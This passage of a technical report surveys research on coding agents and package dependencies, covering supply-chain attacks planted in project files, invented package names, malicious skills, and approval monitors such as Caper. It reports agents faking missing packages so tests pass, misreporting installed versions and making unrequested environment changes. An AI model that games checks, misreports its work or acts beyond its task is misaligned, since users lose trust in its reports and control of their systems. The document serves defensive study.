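The side effects described so far depend on which packages are installed. When an agent uses only the packages a project already has, it runs code that the project's developers have at least chosen. An agent that adds a package may install code that nobody on the team has looked at, and it also installs the package's dependencies.

### How often agents add dependencies

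Much of the evidence comes from one collection of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can review before accepting. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents wrote for fairly popular projects. In 29.5% of them, the agent's changes imported at least one library, counting libraries built into the language. Only 345 pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency to a project's manifest. These added 2,128 dependencies, about six each, partly because a few set up whole new projects. The agents specified a version or version range for 75% of the additions.

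In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) used the same collection and counted every addition, removal and version update separately. They found 117,062 changes, of which agents made 53,277. About 45% of the agents' changes were additions, which is roughly 24,000, or eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found.

Part of the gap comes from coverage. Twist and Zhang studied four programming languages, whereas Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems and some 6,800 more agent pull requests. But those extra pull requests would have to add more than three dependencies each to account for the whole gap. The two teams probably also differ in what they count as an addition. Twist and Zhang's count for JavaScript and TypeScript looks low, because they found external imports in 2,847 pull requests but new dependencies in only nine.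 Neither paper explains the gap. If the 24,000 additions also came about six to a pull request, about 12% of the agents' pull requests would contain them. The true share is probably between 1.3% and 12%, so most agent pull requests add no dependencies.

Singla and colleagues also checked whether each added or updated version had a vulnerability that was already public. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574) and people in 1.64% (659 of 40,110). A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. For 37% of those choices, the fix required moving to a new major version, which can break existing code. The figure for people was 13%.

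People's pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes each on average, and the agents' fewer than two, so the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work. The results therefore don't show that agents are 50% more careless. The difference in work matters even more for the study's other comparison, in which people fixed 1,316 more vulnerabilities than they introduced, while agents introduced 98 more than they fixed. A developer updating a project's old packages will fix many vulnerabilities in the process. The data are a snapshot from November 2025, so they describe agents that are at least a year old.

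### Different packages for the same task

An agent that starts a project from scratch has to choose all of its packages, and its choices vary widely. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three agents build 1,000 projects from fifty programming tasks in four languages. None of the tasks needed an outside service or a login, yet agreement on which packages a task required was as low as 7%. An agent given the same task again rarely chose the same packages, and newer agents were no more consistent.

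The same request can have different hidden side effects from one run to the next because the agent may choose different packages. If one run draws a chart with a library that sends telemetry and the next uses a library that doesn't, a user who checked the packages after the first run has learned little about the second. A lockfile can keep later installs consistent, but only after the agent has chosen the packages.

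### Installations that nobody requested

Pull requests also don't show packages that an agent installs in its workspace, perhaps to get a test running, but leaves out of the final change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do while they work. In some tasks, the agent only had to run or test one function in an existing project, and the researchers had already installed the libraries the project needed. They recorded a violation of "environment integrity" if the agent changed its surroundings more than the task required. Violations included installing a package, but also switching to another version of the project in Git or changing the system's configuration.

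On these tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 committed such a violation in 28% of runs. The highest rate was 53%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The study doesn't count installs separately, so unrequested installs could be most of these violations or only a few.

The same Gemini model had a rate of 11% in a second harness, smolagents, and 5% in a third, Agno. The lowest rate is not a reason to prefer Agno, because the model failed 97.5% of the tasks there. In smolagents, the researchers gave the agent no terminal for running install commands.

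A language model judged whether each run contained a violation. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a 200-run sample, but violations were so rare in that sample that always answering "no violation" would also have scored well. After a standard correction for chance, the agreement was about zero. The violation percentages show that agents make unrequested changes, but they are too uncertain for close comparisons.

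### Tampered setup instructions

An agent that sets up an unfamiliar project takes its list of packages from files that a stranger wrote. For *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, two researchers built small Python projects with working code and planted one kind of problem in each, usually in the README, the manifest or a build file. They asked agents to read the project's files, install all the dependencies and check that the main module could be imported. The request didn't mention security.

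The tests, run in June 2026, covered twelve scenarios and nine pairings of a model with a harness. Each pairing faced most scenarios ten times, but five scenarios used ten different packages with three runs each. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before running the install command. The table shows results for six pairings on nine attacks, including two versions of the untrusted registry.

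| Planted problem (number of runs) | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot | GPT-5.5, Codex | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelt package name (30) | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Missing or moved separator in a name (30) | 30 | 30 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 2 |
| Fake package with a higher version number (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
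| Untrusted registry on the same machine (10) | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet (10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Registry address hidden in the manifest (10) | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Build file that changes `pip`'s settings (10) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version with a known vulnerability (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error message that recommends a package (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

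Agents recognised most wrong names. They nearly always corrected an obvious misspelling such as `tranformers`, but some accepted `azurecore` in place of the real `azure-core`. Cursor, which chose a model automatically for each request, made 46 of the experiment's 91 wrong-name installations.

The agents were much worse at judging where a package came from. `pip`'s `--extra-index-url` option adds a second registry, and many companies use it for their private packages. In one scenario, the README gave a second registry for a private package the project needed. That registry also offered a fake copy of pytest with the version number 99.0.0. `pip` checks both registries and picks the higher version, so it would install the fake. All five pairings with a Claude model caught the fake every time, while the other four almost always installed it. In another scenario, the registry's address was inside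 `requirements.txt`, so the command the agent ran looked ordinary.

No agent refused a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs, although the models could describe the same vulnerabilities when the researchers asked directly. All the agents ignored an error message that told them to install an unrelated package, but they accepted similar instructions in a project's own files.

The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would do better. Most developers probably don't look up the vulnerabilities of every version in a manifest either. Outside the scenarios with ten packages, each result is based on a single example of the attack. A smaller test with JavaScript and Rust packages had similar results for untrusted registries. Only Opus refused an untrusted registry before its code ran, and only when the registry was on the internet.

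### The same model in another harness

In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 refused the registry on the local machine in all 10 runs. Given an identical project in Copilot's command-line tool, the same model caught the attack in 9 of 30 runs. (The table's 1 in 10 comes from a separate, smaller batch.) By contrast, when the registry was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot, where it caught the attack in every run, than in Claude Code, where it never did.

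According to the researchers, Claude Code pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on signs of risk, and Copilot's security instructions make the model more cautious about unfamiliar web domains. The explanation for Claude Code is less certain, because the tests had no user to answer an approval prompt. Changing the harness changes the model's instructions, tools and order of work all at once, so the experiment shows that the harness matters but does not show which part is responsible.

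The run records show that Opus, which succeeded, downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that searched the environment for keys. In one of its failed runs, Sonnet reported that the setup was complete without opening the package.

### Warnings that come too late

Agents sometimes install a package and warn the user about it afterwards. The researchers call this install-then-flag and count it as a failure. It accounted for 68 of the 91 wrong-name installations. Those names didn't exist on the registry, so no harm was done. If an attacker had registered them, the packages' code could have run during installation or at the first import, before the user read the warning.

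A warning after installation is more useful when the problem is a known vulnerability, because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. Opus named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven pairings of model and coding tool never mentioned it. Whether the user gets a warning depends partly on the package manager, since npm prints a security notice after it installs a vulnerable package and `pip` prints nothing. In a test with 20 vulnerable npm packages, Opus passed the notice on to the user every time and GPT-5.5 did so once.

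Agents can also find a problem when asked to look. In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet identified the package every time, but the package's code had already run.

### Security prompts and a check before installation

Asking an agent in advance to be careful helps if the request names the right danger. The researchers gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific instructions about where packages come from. The models caught the registry address hidden in the manifest in none of 15 runs without an instruction and in 93% of runs with the most specific one. The same models had caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment, so the zero was partly chance, but chance doesn't explain an improvement this large.

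None of these instructions made the models refuse a vulnerable version, but an instruction to check versions did. In a test with a single vulnerable package, it raised Sonnet's catches from 2 of 10 to all 10. A user who writes "be careful about where packages come from" therefore can't count on the agent to check their versions.

The researchers also wrote a program of about 400 lines that examines each `pip install` command before it runs. It compares the package names with popular ones, looks for unfamiliar registries, and checks the versions against a vulnerability database. It blocked ten of the eleven attacks they tried, missing only the error-message attack, which every model had caught without help. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. They had designed the program for these attacks, though, and it doesn't cover commands such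 as `uv sync`, which install packages without naming them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models released since June 2026. Newer models may well treat unfamiliar registries more cautiously. But a model's training data can't include vulnerabilities discovered after its training, so looking up versions will remain useful however capable models become.

### Invented package names

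Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register one of them, and wait for someone to install it. This is known as slopsquatting.

The best current figures come from the November 2026 version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. An earlier study asked models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have hardly improved, but the one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, does about as well as the commercial ones.

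These rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct import lines as invented packages. A Python package can have a different name from the module it provides. For example, `import yaml` loads a module from the package PyYAML.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, while some of the registrations may have been made by researchers protecting the names. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public during that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect a modest one. The models also suggested at least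 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware.

Churilov tested single answers, but an agent with a terminal can sometimes correct a wrong package name. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the command fails and the agent can look for the right name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* includes a check in which a project imported the library Celery but its documentation didn't name the package. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run, though Celery is well known, which may have made this easier. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error to prompt a correction.

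*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop a model from inventing any package names in install commands. A language model writes a name in small pieces, and a registry's list of packages is finite. Whenever the model is writing an install command, the system removes every next piece that can't lead to a name on the list. This reduced invented names from 11.6% to zero for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an older open model, and to zero for the four other models tested. It added at most 0.3 seconds to an answer. The method guarantees only that a name exists. Once an attacker registers a package, its name is on the registry's list too, so blocking such packages would require a list that leaves out any that nobody has vetted.

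### When a package can't be installed

Some packages exist but the agent can't install them, for example because they are on a company's private server. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built four projects that each needed such a package and asked agents to get the tests to pass. The honest response was to report that the setup was impossible. The agents usually wrote a stand-in with the missing package's name, and the tests passed. Both harnesses in the study recorded most of these runs as successes.

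In one set of runs with the model Qwen3.5 Plus, all 16 ended with a stand-in. After Matter added an explicit rule against stand-ins, 15 of 24 runs still ended with one. In a simpler harness that combined the rule with a clear way for the agent to stop and report, none of 16 runs contained a stand-in.

A stand-in doesn't contact anyone's server, but using one means the real package never runs during testing. If a colleague later installs the project on a machine that can reach the private server, the package's code runs there for the first time, along with any side effects.

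An agent's summary of what it installed may be wrong. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), a test in which agents had to get research code ready to run, agents sometimes reported a version they had assumed instead of the one the package manager had installed. The package manager's list of installed packages is more reliable and quick to check.

### Skills and the packages they bring back

A saved skill repeats an agent's choice of packages every time someone sets it up on a new machine. A skill contains instructions and can also include scripts and a manifest, and people publish skills for others to use. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public collection, as of March 2026.

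Most of these skills declare no packages. Among the 3,128 whose package versions the researchers could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on a version with a known vulnerability. In 78% of those, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerabilities the researchers could recheck were still there, although authors had updated more than half of the affected skills by then.

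Very few of these flaws can do any harm. For an attacker to use one through the agent, the skill has to load the vulnerable package and pass the agent's input to the faulty function. The researchers found only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%) that do both. Many of the others listed a package but never imported it. Mistakes in the skills' own scripts were more dangerous. When the researchers attacked 22 of them in a sandbox, 21 of the attacks worked.

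The 3.0% figure applies to accidental flaws that need input from an attacker. It is weak evidence about install scripts, startup files or telemetry, which need no such input. A package that a skill lists but never imports is still installed with the rest, and npm or Python may run some of its code.

A skill's instructions can matter more than its manifest. Claude Code doesn't automatically run a skill's setup script, but the model reads the instruction file whenever it uses the skill and may follow the commands in it. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills have a risky installation command in that file, such as one that downloads a script and runs it immediately, compared with about 40 that have one in a setup script. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that exploit this to steer an agent towards packages of the attacker's choice, including ones whose names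 the agent would not otherwise have invented.

Someone who saves a skill has to decide whether to pin its package versions with a lockfile. About 70% of the ClawHub skills that use npm have no lockfile, so their package versions can change with each new installation. A lockfile prevents that but keeps old vulnerabilities in place until someone updates it. Attackers can reach very few of those vulnerabilities, so a lockfile seems better for most skills, provided the versions it records were safe to begin with.

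## What reading the agent's code can and cannot show

When an agent finishes a task, the user or a colleague usually reviews its change, meaning the lines it wrote and perhaps the commands it ran. The cases described so far suggest an argument that such a review misses most of what matters:

1. Most of the code that runs is outside the agent's change.
2. The same text can have different effects, depending on the installed versions, the files around it and the available credentials.
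3. Reviewers rarely read the code of dependencies.
4. A published package can differ from its public source, so even a reviewer who reads that source may not have read the code that runs.
5. So reading the agent's code reveals little about its effects outside the program.

The premises are broadly right, although the evidence about reviewers' habits is thin. The conclusion is too sweeping as it stands.

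### How much of the code is outside the change

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) used npm's records up to April 2018 to trace each package's direct and indirect dependencies. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and the 39 maintainers who could publish new versions of them. The earlier estimate about install scripts is based on the figure of 79 packages.

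*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports a median of 11 transitive dependencies among 10,000 popular npm packages. The mean is much higher, at 66, because a few packages have very large dependency trees. Applications typically have more dependencies. Among 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm but aren't packages themselves, the medians were 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, or 23 and 848 when tools that only developers need are included.

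The number also depends heavily on the language. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The mean number of dependencies was 84 for npm and 80 for Java's Maven, but 29 for Rust, 10 for PyPI and about 1 for CocoaPods, which serves Apple's platforms. The samples are small, with a wide spread, and the npm count includes development tools. Still, a Python package seems to bring in much less outside code than a JavaScript one, so the premise is weaker for a short Python script with one modest import than for a new website.

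Counting packages overstates how much of their code runs, because a program typically calls only a small part of each library. *KubeCap* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which requests a program can make to the operating system. The tool follows only the functions the program can reach from its starting point, because scanning all the dependency code would produce "an overwhelming number of false positives". Install scripts and import-time code are exceptions because they run even if the program never calls any of the library's functions.

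Most library code has no outside effect even when it runs. For example, a function that multiplies two tables of numbers only calculates. The size of a dependency tree therefore indicates how much code a reviewer hasn't read, but it doesn't measure how many hidden side effects there are. The unread code can include packages like `insight` and `analytics-node`, two npm packages that Zimmermann and colleagues give as examples. Both exist to send usage data, and their makers document this clearly, but a developer who receives one as a transitive dependency may not know it is there.

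### The same text with different effects

If a manifest allows a range of versions, npm can install different packages each time. Naming exact versions in the manifest fixes only the direct dependencies. He et al. simulated installations at five dates over a year, first with each project's own manifest and then with every direct dependency pinned. In the median case, pinning reduced the number of dependency links that allowed automatic updates only from 65 to 60. A lockfile also fixes the versions of indirect dependencies.

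Credentials and settings matter too. The review classifier published its training run only on a machine that had the tracker's package and key.

The files in the project can change a command's effect just as much. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to delete old build files and recompile a program. What `clean` deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of build instructions. It might delete only the build folder, or it might delete the source code and the project's history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

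### YoloFS and eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. In 52 reports, a filter failed because it checked a command's wording rather than its effect. In 31, users had approved prompts that didn't reveal what the command would do, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`.

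In 130 of the reports, the model itself did something the user hadn't wanted, and no hidden side effect was involved. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats an unquoted `~` as the home directory. A careful reader could have caught that in the command. The reports can't show how common either problem is, since people mostly publish failures that are dramatic or interesting.

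Zhong and colleagues varied how well the 11 projects concealed the damage. In three, the harmful step was in a readable script. In three more, a Makefile called the script, and in two the agent would have had to follow a longer chain of files. The last three used compiled programs without their source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so inspecting them would have been easy. Yet Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. Copilot also avoided it once, after reading the packaging scripts.

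The researchers then ran Claude Code on YoloFS, a filesystem they had built for agents. YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk and keeps every change in a staging area, leaving the real files untouched until the user accepts the changes. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

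With this list, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it. In one of these, a tool meant to tidy the source code deleted two documentation files. The agent noticed and restored the snapshot before it read the script.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, the deployment script described earlier deleted the original source files. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude Code decided this was expected. The user could still have rejected the changes, because they were only staged. An agent can see what a command did and still not be able to tell whether the user wanted it.

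### Caper and the safe twins

Wu and colleagues turned these tasks into a controlled comparison. They started from 13 of Zhong and colleagues' projects and wrote tools that do what the user asks but also delete or overwrite one file the request doesn't mention. They concealed the harm in the same four ways, which gave 102 dangerous tasks. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. An approval system that judges only the request and the command has no basis for distinguishing the two.

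Caper, the system they tested, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. First it saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access. It then runs the command once while a tracing program records the processes the command starts, the files it uses, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.

The raw record is too long to be useful, because even a simple command opens many system files. Caper condenses it into an effects report:

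- It subtracts the file accesses that the shell and the tracing program make on their own, which it measured when the container started.
- It compares the project before and after the command to find lasting changes. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed.
- It lists attempted connections and printed output, along with the files that the same process had read beforehand, since the data may have come from them.
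- It notes any reading of password or key files, even if nothing else happened, but doesn't copy the secrets.
- It groups repeated events, counts whatever it leaves out, and limits the report to 8 KB.

A second language model then receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one deployment task, the report included a source file whose only line had become `// removed`. Caper blocked the command, and the agent itself copied the files to the staging folder.

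Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper reduced this to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. With the six other systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. One of these was Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. It blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in the same number of safe twins. In Anthropic's own test on real cases of agents doing more than the user had asked, Auto Mode missed 17% of the cases. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the reviewer.

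YoloFS had the lowest rate of the six, at 35.3%. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, a slightly smaller share than in the original experiment, which used a different model. The rate doesn't account for the user's final review, which is part of YoloFS's design and might have caught some of the remaining harm.

Caper's safety meant that some tasks went unfinished. The agent completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks without harm, and in nearly a third it avoided the damage but didn't complete the task.

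Wu and colleagues also varied what the approving model could see:

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and effects report | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and effects report | 1.0% | 0% |

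When the model saw more of the conversation, it prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless commands. It could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones only when it had the effects report. It did even better with just the command and the report than when it also had the full conversation. That difference is only seven tasks, but the conversation may have given the model reasons to excuse a change, much as Claude Code excused the deleted source files.

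The experiment tested only one kind of hidden side effect, in which code in the project deleted or overwrote a file. It did not test telemetry, writes to shared services, or harmful code in downloaded packages. The researchers designed both Caper and the tasks. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, another team's benchmark that includes leaked secrets and unwanted network traffic. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with the next best system, and 19.7% with an agent that had no approval step.

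An effects report would probably help less with telemetry. For the review classifier, it would list a connection to Hugging Face whether the libraries were sending usage data or only fetching the model. The program would fail before training anything if the network were off, but if it were on, Caper couldn't undo a run that had already appeared in the team's tracker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback can't reverse effects outside the container, and that a tool may behave differently the next time it runs.

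### Who reads the dependencies

No study in this literature seems to count how often reviewers open a dependency's code, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns lockfiles, which change whenever an agent adds a package. In interviews by Gamage and colleagues, all five developers who used npm or pnpm found lockfiles too long and hard to read. Most of the developers who kept lockfiles in their projects said they checked the packages' names, addresses and versions, and the number of indirect dependencies. None checked the hashes of the packages' contents.

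Code review websites make lockfiles easy to skip. GitHub lets a project mark files as generated, which hides their changes by default. Atlassian's *Exclude files from pull request diffs* describes a similar setting for its own service and gives lockfiles as an example. Several years ago, in *Fold package managers lock files*, the developer ofirnk asked for a browser extension to collapse these files because "many (me included) never review the diff itself". Someone replied that GitHub already did so. The remark is weak evidence because it comes from one developer, but it is consistent with the interviews.

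A reviewer can't assume that somebody else has read the packages' code. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, checked recent updates of the thousand most downloaded packages in each of four registries. They counted a change as reviewed if a second person had approved, merged or committed it. Even by this generous standard, the median update had only 27.2% of its changed code reviewed, and 36.5% of updates had none. The median was 52.7% for PyPI and 5.9% for npm, although the npm figure may be too low because the method couldn't trace code that a tool had converted before publication. The data are from 2021, before coding agents could have affected them.

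### Packages that differ from their public source

Someone investigating a dependency may read its public repository, which has the history and discussions. But the installed package is a separate copy that somebody uploaded to the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that npm doesn't require a package to have a public repository, and that if it has one, the repository's contributors don't need to have any control over what is published on npm.

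Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of the updates they examined contained at least one file that was missing from the repository. The share was about 34% for both npm and PyPI, but 1.9% for Rust's registry. Most of these files seem to have an innocent explanation. On npm, 89% were JavaScript or related files, which a build tool may have generated from source code in another form. On PyPI, many were generated files for C and C++ code. Developers probably included other files by accident.

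A stricter check is to rebuild a package from its public source and compare the result with the published version. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this automatically for 34,005 packages from four registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed only in details that don't affect what runs, such as timestamps and documentation. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, 52.9% of the completed npm rebuilds matched, compared with 64.6% for PyPI and 87.4% for Rust. But only about half of the npm and PyPI attempts got as far as a comparison, so the researchers could confirm about 27% of these npm packages and 32% of the PyPI ones. They had already excluded packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

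A mismatch between a published package and a rebuild of it is poor evidence of tampering. Solarin and colleagues investigated 134 packages they couldn't reproduce exactly and found that the most common cause of mismatches was a different version of a build tool or dependency, followed by changes and extra files that the project's own automated build had introduced.

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, found a similar result for popular PyPI packages without compiled parts. The two rebuilding tools they used produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of the releases that built successfully. Yet for 83.9% and 93.8% of those releases, the Python code in the published package matched the repository, apart from comments and formatting. Most differences were in metadata, such as the name and version of the build tool.

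Signed records of origin, called attestations, were supposed to make this easier. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on rebuilding packages, npm introduced them in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. Solarin and colleagues found that 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had one, depending on the registry. Among those packages, using the attestation raised the share the researchers could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points, because it doesn't record everything needed to repeat the build.

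Ordinary packages often differ from their source, but seldom in ways that matter. The difference matters most in an attack like the one on axios, where the malicious releases had no counterpart on GitHub. A reviewer can avoid the problem by reading the installed files instead of the repository, unless those files are compiled or compressed into an unreadable form.

### What names and reputations reveal

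An agent's change names the packages it uses directly, so a reviewer can learn a lot from reading it. A reviewer who sees `import cocoindex` can look up that library's telemetry, and `import boto3` strongly suggests that the program uses Amazon's services. Most of the telemetry described earlier came from libraries that a program would import by name.

But the names cover only a small part of what gets installed. In the median GitHub project that He and colleagues studied, the manifest listed 11 of about 161 packages. In the classifier example, neither the program nor the install command mentioned `wandb`, the package that published the run.

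A package's reputation is also evidence. Imtiaz and Williams observed that packages from organisations such as Google and AWS were likely to have every update fully reviewed. Trust is also concentrated in few enough maintainers and packages that someone could check much of it. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 of npm's more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts, and that checking the new releases of 300 packages would have a similar effect. A team that uses only well-known packages benefits from this concentration without reading any code.

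Axios and litellm had good reputations when attackers hijacked them. Reputation is also better evidence about malice than about hidden side effects in general. MLflow and Hugging Face's libraries are among the best known in their field, and they send telemetry by default. A reviewer who recognises the names can be fairly confident that the makers mean no harm, but still doesn't know what the program will send.

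### AI that reads the whole dependency tree

The premise that dependencies go unread is about human reviewers. A language model can read far more code than a person would, and some agents already do. Opus, for example, unpacked a suspicious package before installing it. If every review included reading the dependencies this way, the premise would mostly no longer hold.

The predicted-effects row in the table above comes from a small test of this idea. Before each command ran, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted what would happen. It could follow references three levels deep and read up to 16 files, but it could not read compiled programs. The approving model then received this prediction instead of the effects report. Harm fell to 3.9%, occurring in four fewer tasks than with observed effects.

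The approving model nevertheless blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, partly because it blocked every twin in which the tool was a compiled program. But it also blocked 46% of the twins in which the tool was a single readable script, where a correct reading would have found nothing wrong. A user whose agent stopped at nearly half of all harmless scripts would soon turn the check off.

This may be a weakness of the model rather than of reading code as a method. To check their labels, Wu and colleagues gave two models the complete code of each tool and the complete list of file changes. The models judged all 204 tasks correctly, three times each. Because they saw the file changes too, the result doesn't show that the code alone would have been enough. Still, a more capable model would probably wrongly flag fewer short scripts. These projects were tiny, so it's unclear whether it would do as well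 with 150 real packages.

Some of the relevant facts aren't in the code, even if the reader follows it into every dependency. The destination of the classifier's training run depended on an environment variable and a setting in an online account. A model with access to the machine could read the variable, and perhaps the account setting. It couldn't read code that a package downloads later, as the malware in indexed-btree did.

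Even if AI reviewers become very good at finding hidden side effects, they will do it by reading much more than the agent's code. Their success would count against the premise that nobody reads dependencies, but the claim that the agent's own code is insufficient would still hold.

### Capability analysis

Reviewers could also use a program that lists what each package is able to do. Capslock, Google's tool for the Go language, follows the calls that a package's functions make until they reach sensitive operations in Go's standard library. It then reports capabilities such as using the network, changing files or starting other programs. This is static analysis, meaning the tool examines the code without running it.

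Such a list is most useful when a capability doesn't fit the package's purpose. For example, a library that keeps entries in sorted order doesn't need to contact a server. If one version can't use the network and the next one can, a reviewer knows where to look without reading either version in full. Capability analysis could expose this kind of mismatch in the malicious package that axios installed, which was presented as a cryptography library but had a script that downloaded a program from the internet.

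The method works less well for packages that need broad powers. The classifier's libraries need the network to fetch a model, so "uses the network" would be true of them with or without telemetry. Static analysis also reports everything a package could do, which is usually much more than it will do in a particular program. KubeCap limits this by following only reachable functions. Python is harder to analyse than Go because a Python program can choose which module to load while it runs, and many Python packages contain compiled code from other languages.

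*GoLeash* (2025) describes a system that watches Go programs as they run. Developers first run their program in a trusted environment, using tests or typical work, while GoLeash records which capabilities each package uses and which chain of packages led to each use. Once someone has reviewed this list, it becomes the policy for later runs. If a package had only read files and an update made it open a network connection, that would violate the policy. However, any telemetry active during the initial runs would also be on the list, and the reviewer would have to recognise it. A legitimate feature that those runs never used would be missing, so using it later would look like a violation.

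### The conclusion that survives

Someone reading the agent's code can usually see the outside effects that the agent itself asked for, such as uploading a file or deleting a folder. The original conclusion, that a reader can learn little about outside effects from the code, is wrong for these cases. The 130 reports in which the model did the wrong thing suggest that such mistakes are worth looking for.

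Reading an agent's code can show that an outside effect is likely, but it can rarely show that there won't be any others. To rule them out, a reviewer needs more evidence, such as the installed versions and their code, the environment variables and account settings, or a record of what happened when the program ran. Ruling out other effects from the agent's code alone is hardest when the program has many dependencies and access to credentials. It is easiest for a short script that imports only Python's standard library, but even then, another package in the same environment may have a startup file that runs first.

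A reviewer who approves the classifier because most packages do no harm is relying on experience with packages in general. The reviewer may well be right, but would reach the same judgement about almost any other twelve lines that used the same libraries.

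## Ways to prevent or contain effects the code does not show

Someone who can't rule out hidden side effects by reading the code can still make them less likely or less harmful. Some measures control which packages reach the machine, and others limit what any code can do once it runs.

### Pinned versions with hashes

Besides using a lockfile, a Python user can run `pip` with `--require-hashes`. `pip` then installs a package only if it is on a prepared list and matches its recorded hash, a fingerprint of its contents.

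The hash matters because a version number doesn't always identify a single file. A Python release can contain several wheels for different machines, and an attacker who took over a project could add a malicious wheel to an old release that people had already pinned. According to Robert, PyPI introduced its fourteen-day limit on adding files to a release to prevent this. A hash also protects users during those fourteen days, when new files are still allowed.

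Pinning keeps out new releases and altered files but doesn't change what the pinned versions do. A pinned copy of MLflow still sends telemetry. If a lockfile had been created during the axios attack, every colleague who installed from it would have received the malicious release until npm removed it. Pinning also delays security fixes, and each lockfile update could install something harmful.

### Waiting periods

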